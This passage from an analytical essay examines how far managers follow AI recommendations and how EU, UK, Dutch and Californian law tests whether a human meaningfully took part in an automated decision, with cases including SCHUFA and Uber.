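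These answers are compatible because the questions differed. An executive might doubt her own plan when the AI disagrees, discuss it with the AI, and end up doing what it recommended. She would be among Confluent's 70%, but in Capgemini's survey she would probably say that she works with the AI, not that she follows it. The 1% therefore doesn't measure how often executives end up doing what the AI recommends. If half of those who go back to the AI accept its recommendation, about 29% of executives follow it, even without counting those who first consult their team.

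Capgemini's survey is the most useful of these because it let respondents choose from several ways of responding to a disagreement. It also found that many executives are uncomfortable about openly disclosing their use of AI, which suggests that surveys may understate that use. 29% said that AI's main role in their decisions was to extend or challenge their strategic thinking, but 78% expected that to be its main role within three years.

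How much executives trust AI depends partly on what it does. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey commissioned by the software company SAS of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Nearly 90% said AI agents play some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted such agents, compared with about 75% for generative AI in general. At least a fifth of respondents therefore work in organisations where agents play a part in decisions but did not say they trusted them.

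### Where answers and behaviour part

People may also give an honest answer that hides how much AI has influenced them. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw advice and then revised it. On average, they moved about 65% of the way towards advice from a company AI system and 55% of the way towards a human expert's, though the gap could be due to chance. When they saw advice from two AI systems together, their first forecast carried only about 35% of the weight in their final one. Most could truthfully have said they didn't follow the AI, because they had settled on a figure of their own. Their forecasts also became more accurate on average.

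Records of behaviour can be just as ambiguous. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined 108 reports by security analysts who investigated possible cyberattacks with an AI assistant. The analysts reused at least some of the AI's text in 91% of the reports, but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. In the 34 reports where they didn't keep it, they usually kept the AI's evidence and analysis but recommended no action. They removed the recommendation in 24 of the 40 cases where the AI was uncertain and in 10 of the 30 where it had found an attack. The same reports could therefore support an analyst's claim to use what the AI provides or a claim to decide independently.

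A log of accepted recommendations can also make a manager seem less careful than she was. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses AI output unchanged may have thought hard before deciding that it needed no changes. Only the manager can report that thinking, what she wanted a decision to achieve, and whether she felt free to refuse.

Managers' accounts of how far the AI changed their minds are much less reliable. The data analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' study seldom mentioned the AI agent whose choices they had followed, so in an interview they would have seemed to have decided independently.

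Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis suspect that managers may defend their autonomy more strongly as AI improves, even as their actual influence declines. If so, interviews would become more reassuring as symbolic autonomy spread. The pump company could test for this with small repeat orders that two foundries can fill equally well, so that following the recommendation would do no harm. If the director agreed beforehand, a coin toss could decide which foundry the AI recommends each time, and she would write down her reasons as usual. If she praised A's prices whenever the coin favoured A, and B's punctuality whenever it favoured B, her written reasons would not be the real grounds for her decisions.

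## Legal tests of whether a human really decided

If the director's written reasons for choosing a foundry are not her real ones, this mostly affects the company itself. The laws on automated decisions protect individuals, so neither foundry could use them to contest the ranking. Job applicants could be protected, however. Suppose the pump company advertises a job for a buyer, software scores the 200 applicants, and the director rejects the lowest 150 with one click each. Those applicants may be entitled to an explanation, a chance to object and a review by a person, but only if the law treats the rejections as automated rather than as the director's own decisions.

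This gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process, which can take very little time. At two seconds a click, the director would need five minutes for all 150. If that were enough, any company could avoid the rules, so courts and regulators have had to define what she must do besides clicking.

### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their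 view and contest the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

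The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally couldn't. The GDPR therefore prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

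The Court inferred the score's influence from what usually happened to applicants, without examining how bank staff handled each file. A bank therefore can't easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. But a loan officer who studied every file and agreed that low scorers were bad risks could produce the same refusals as one who never opened a file. The ruling also doesn't specify what percentage of low scorers must be refused for the rule to apply, so a bank that lends to one in five of them can't easily tell whether it is covered.

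### Uber's human reviewers

The Dutch courts had to look more closely at what reviewers did. Uber used software to detect possible fraud by drivers. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, Uber deactivated an account only after two employees on its risk team agreed. Four drivers Uber had accused of fraud demanded information about these decisions, and the first court accepted Uber's argument that people had made them.

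In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' review was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that a reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. A second employee's agreement therefore adds very little if both employees see the same fraud alert and neither can properly question it.

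A linked case concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that drivers wanted information about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated deactivations, fraud scores and the assignment of rides as automated decisions.

The court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions. But the dispute was about access to information, so the ruling did not establish whether any driver had committed fraud.

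The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €825 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* reports the authority's finding that computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivations and that its temporary suspensions of suspected fraudsters were usually brief. The appeal court decided that human review had little influence, whereas the regulator says that in some cases no human made the decision.

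### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from data. The rule has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

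The Act permits most automated decisions and sets tighter limits mainly on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. But companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The test therefore determines a company's duties more than whether it may use the software.

The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An override button that nobody presses might satisfy that test, but it would not count as meaningful involvement under the general rule.

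The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, explains the general rule in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person involved in a decision should:

- review it at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
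- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, and the company should record what the person did.

Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because designers do their work long before anyone applies. However, if a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, the ICO regards the decision as the business's own. Similarly, if the director requires every applicant to have a driving licence, the software that rejects those without one is applying her decision. But if she gives "adaptability" a weight of 30% and a model scores each person's adaptability, the software is making the evaluation. She may then greatly influence the ranking without being involved in any applicant's rejection.

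The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their recruitment software only supported their decisions, while the evidence indicated that they were using it to make them. In one case study, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated. In a single recruitment round, a person may therefore choose the winner while software rejects most of the others. In another example, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement, a recruiter weighs every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult their CVs.

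To pass this test, the director might need ten minutes for each of her 150 rejections, or 25 hours in total. She could instead treat them as automated and offer the safeguards. If ten applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, she would spend five hours on them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this kind of review, "human intervention", which follows an automated decision, from "human involvement", which is part of making the decision. Offering the safeguards might serve applicants better than hurried checks of all 150 rejections, as long as applicants know about the decision and feel able to challenge it.

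The guidance may still change. The ICO put the draft out for consultation and, in August 2026, was also preparing a statutory code of practice, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the draft covers an "extremely narrow area" because it applies only to significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

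### California's rules and the EU AI Act

California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) sets out three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

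An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The agency dropped this wording after public comments, partly to simplify compliance. The draft could have covered a ranking that the director studies carefully and usually follows, but the final rules do not. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that this makes the final rules narrower than the Colorado Privacy Act, which also governs automated processing that people review. Businesses in California have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

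The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system before anyone uses it. Its current text on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system's output.

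For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Each must have the necessary "competence, training and authority". Uber also had two people agree, but it could not show that their review was more than symbolic.

Article 14 does not apply yet. A law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

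### Where the written tests differ

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the output | The system must make this possible | Required, with suitable training | Required |
| Other information | Not mentioned | The person must consider the data and factors behind the decision | The person must review other relevant information |
| Power to change the result | The system must make this possible | Required before the decision takes effect | Required |
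| Active review | The system must make effective oversight possible | Required for every decision | Required for a decision to count as having human involvement |

The row on other information may matter most to the quality of decisions, because a director who calls a former employer may learn something that the software lacks. California's wording comes closest to requiring this, although it doesn't specify how much information is enough. A reviewer could satisfy the UK draft by looking at the same data again, even though the recruiter in the ICO's example also had CVs.

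None of the three sets a minimum number of overrides. This is sensible, because a target would push managers to reject good advice, and someone who agrees with the software after weighing the case has still made a decision. But a manager who has the authority to override may be afraid to use it, since departing from a recommendation can bring a penalty. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendations and should not suffer for overriding them. The five criteria in the new draft leave out the second point, though the ICO does not present them as a complete list.

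### What it means to pass

If the rejections fail one of these tests because the director had no time to read the applications, or could not change a score she thought was wrong, she had authority over them in name only, however the company's procedures described her role.

Passing these tests shows much less than failing them. The bail judges described earlier were free to override the algorithm, and most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The tests also check only for relying too much on the system, so a director who studies every score and then ignores the accurate ones because she dislikes computers would still pass.

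The reviewer's involvement can even leave applicants with less protection. If she considers an application properly but misjudges it, the applicant loses the special rights that come with an automated decision, though laws against discrimination still apply. An applicant rejected by more accurate software would keep those rights. A reasonable defence of the tests is that people have an interest in having someone consider their case and answer for the result, even if decisions are somewhat less accurate. But the GDPR's recitals also give reducing errors and preventing discrimination as aims, and a human reviewer guarantees neither.

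It is also hard to prove that someone has passed such a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle requirements such as staying aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming the bias in the Act. A company can record that its managers attended a course on automation bias, but a manager who remembers the course may still accept a wrong score when busy. Similarly, a log can show that a manager had each application open for ten minutes, but that doesn't prove the manager reviewed it.

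The pump company could get better evidence by adding fictitious applications with deliberately wrong scores to the director's pile, after telling her that it sometimes does this. If she normally caught half of such errors, she would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing all of them in a batch of ten. The company would also need to add some with correct scores, because a director who overturned every score would catch all ten errors.
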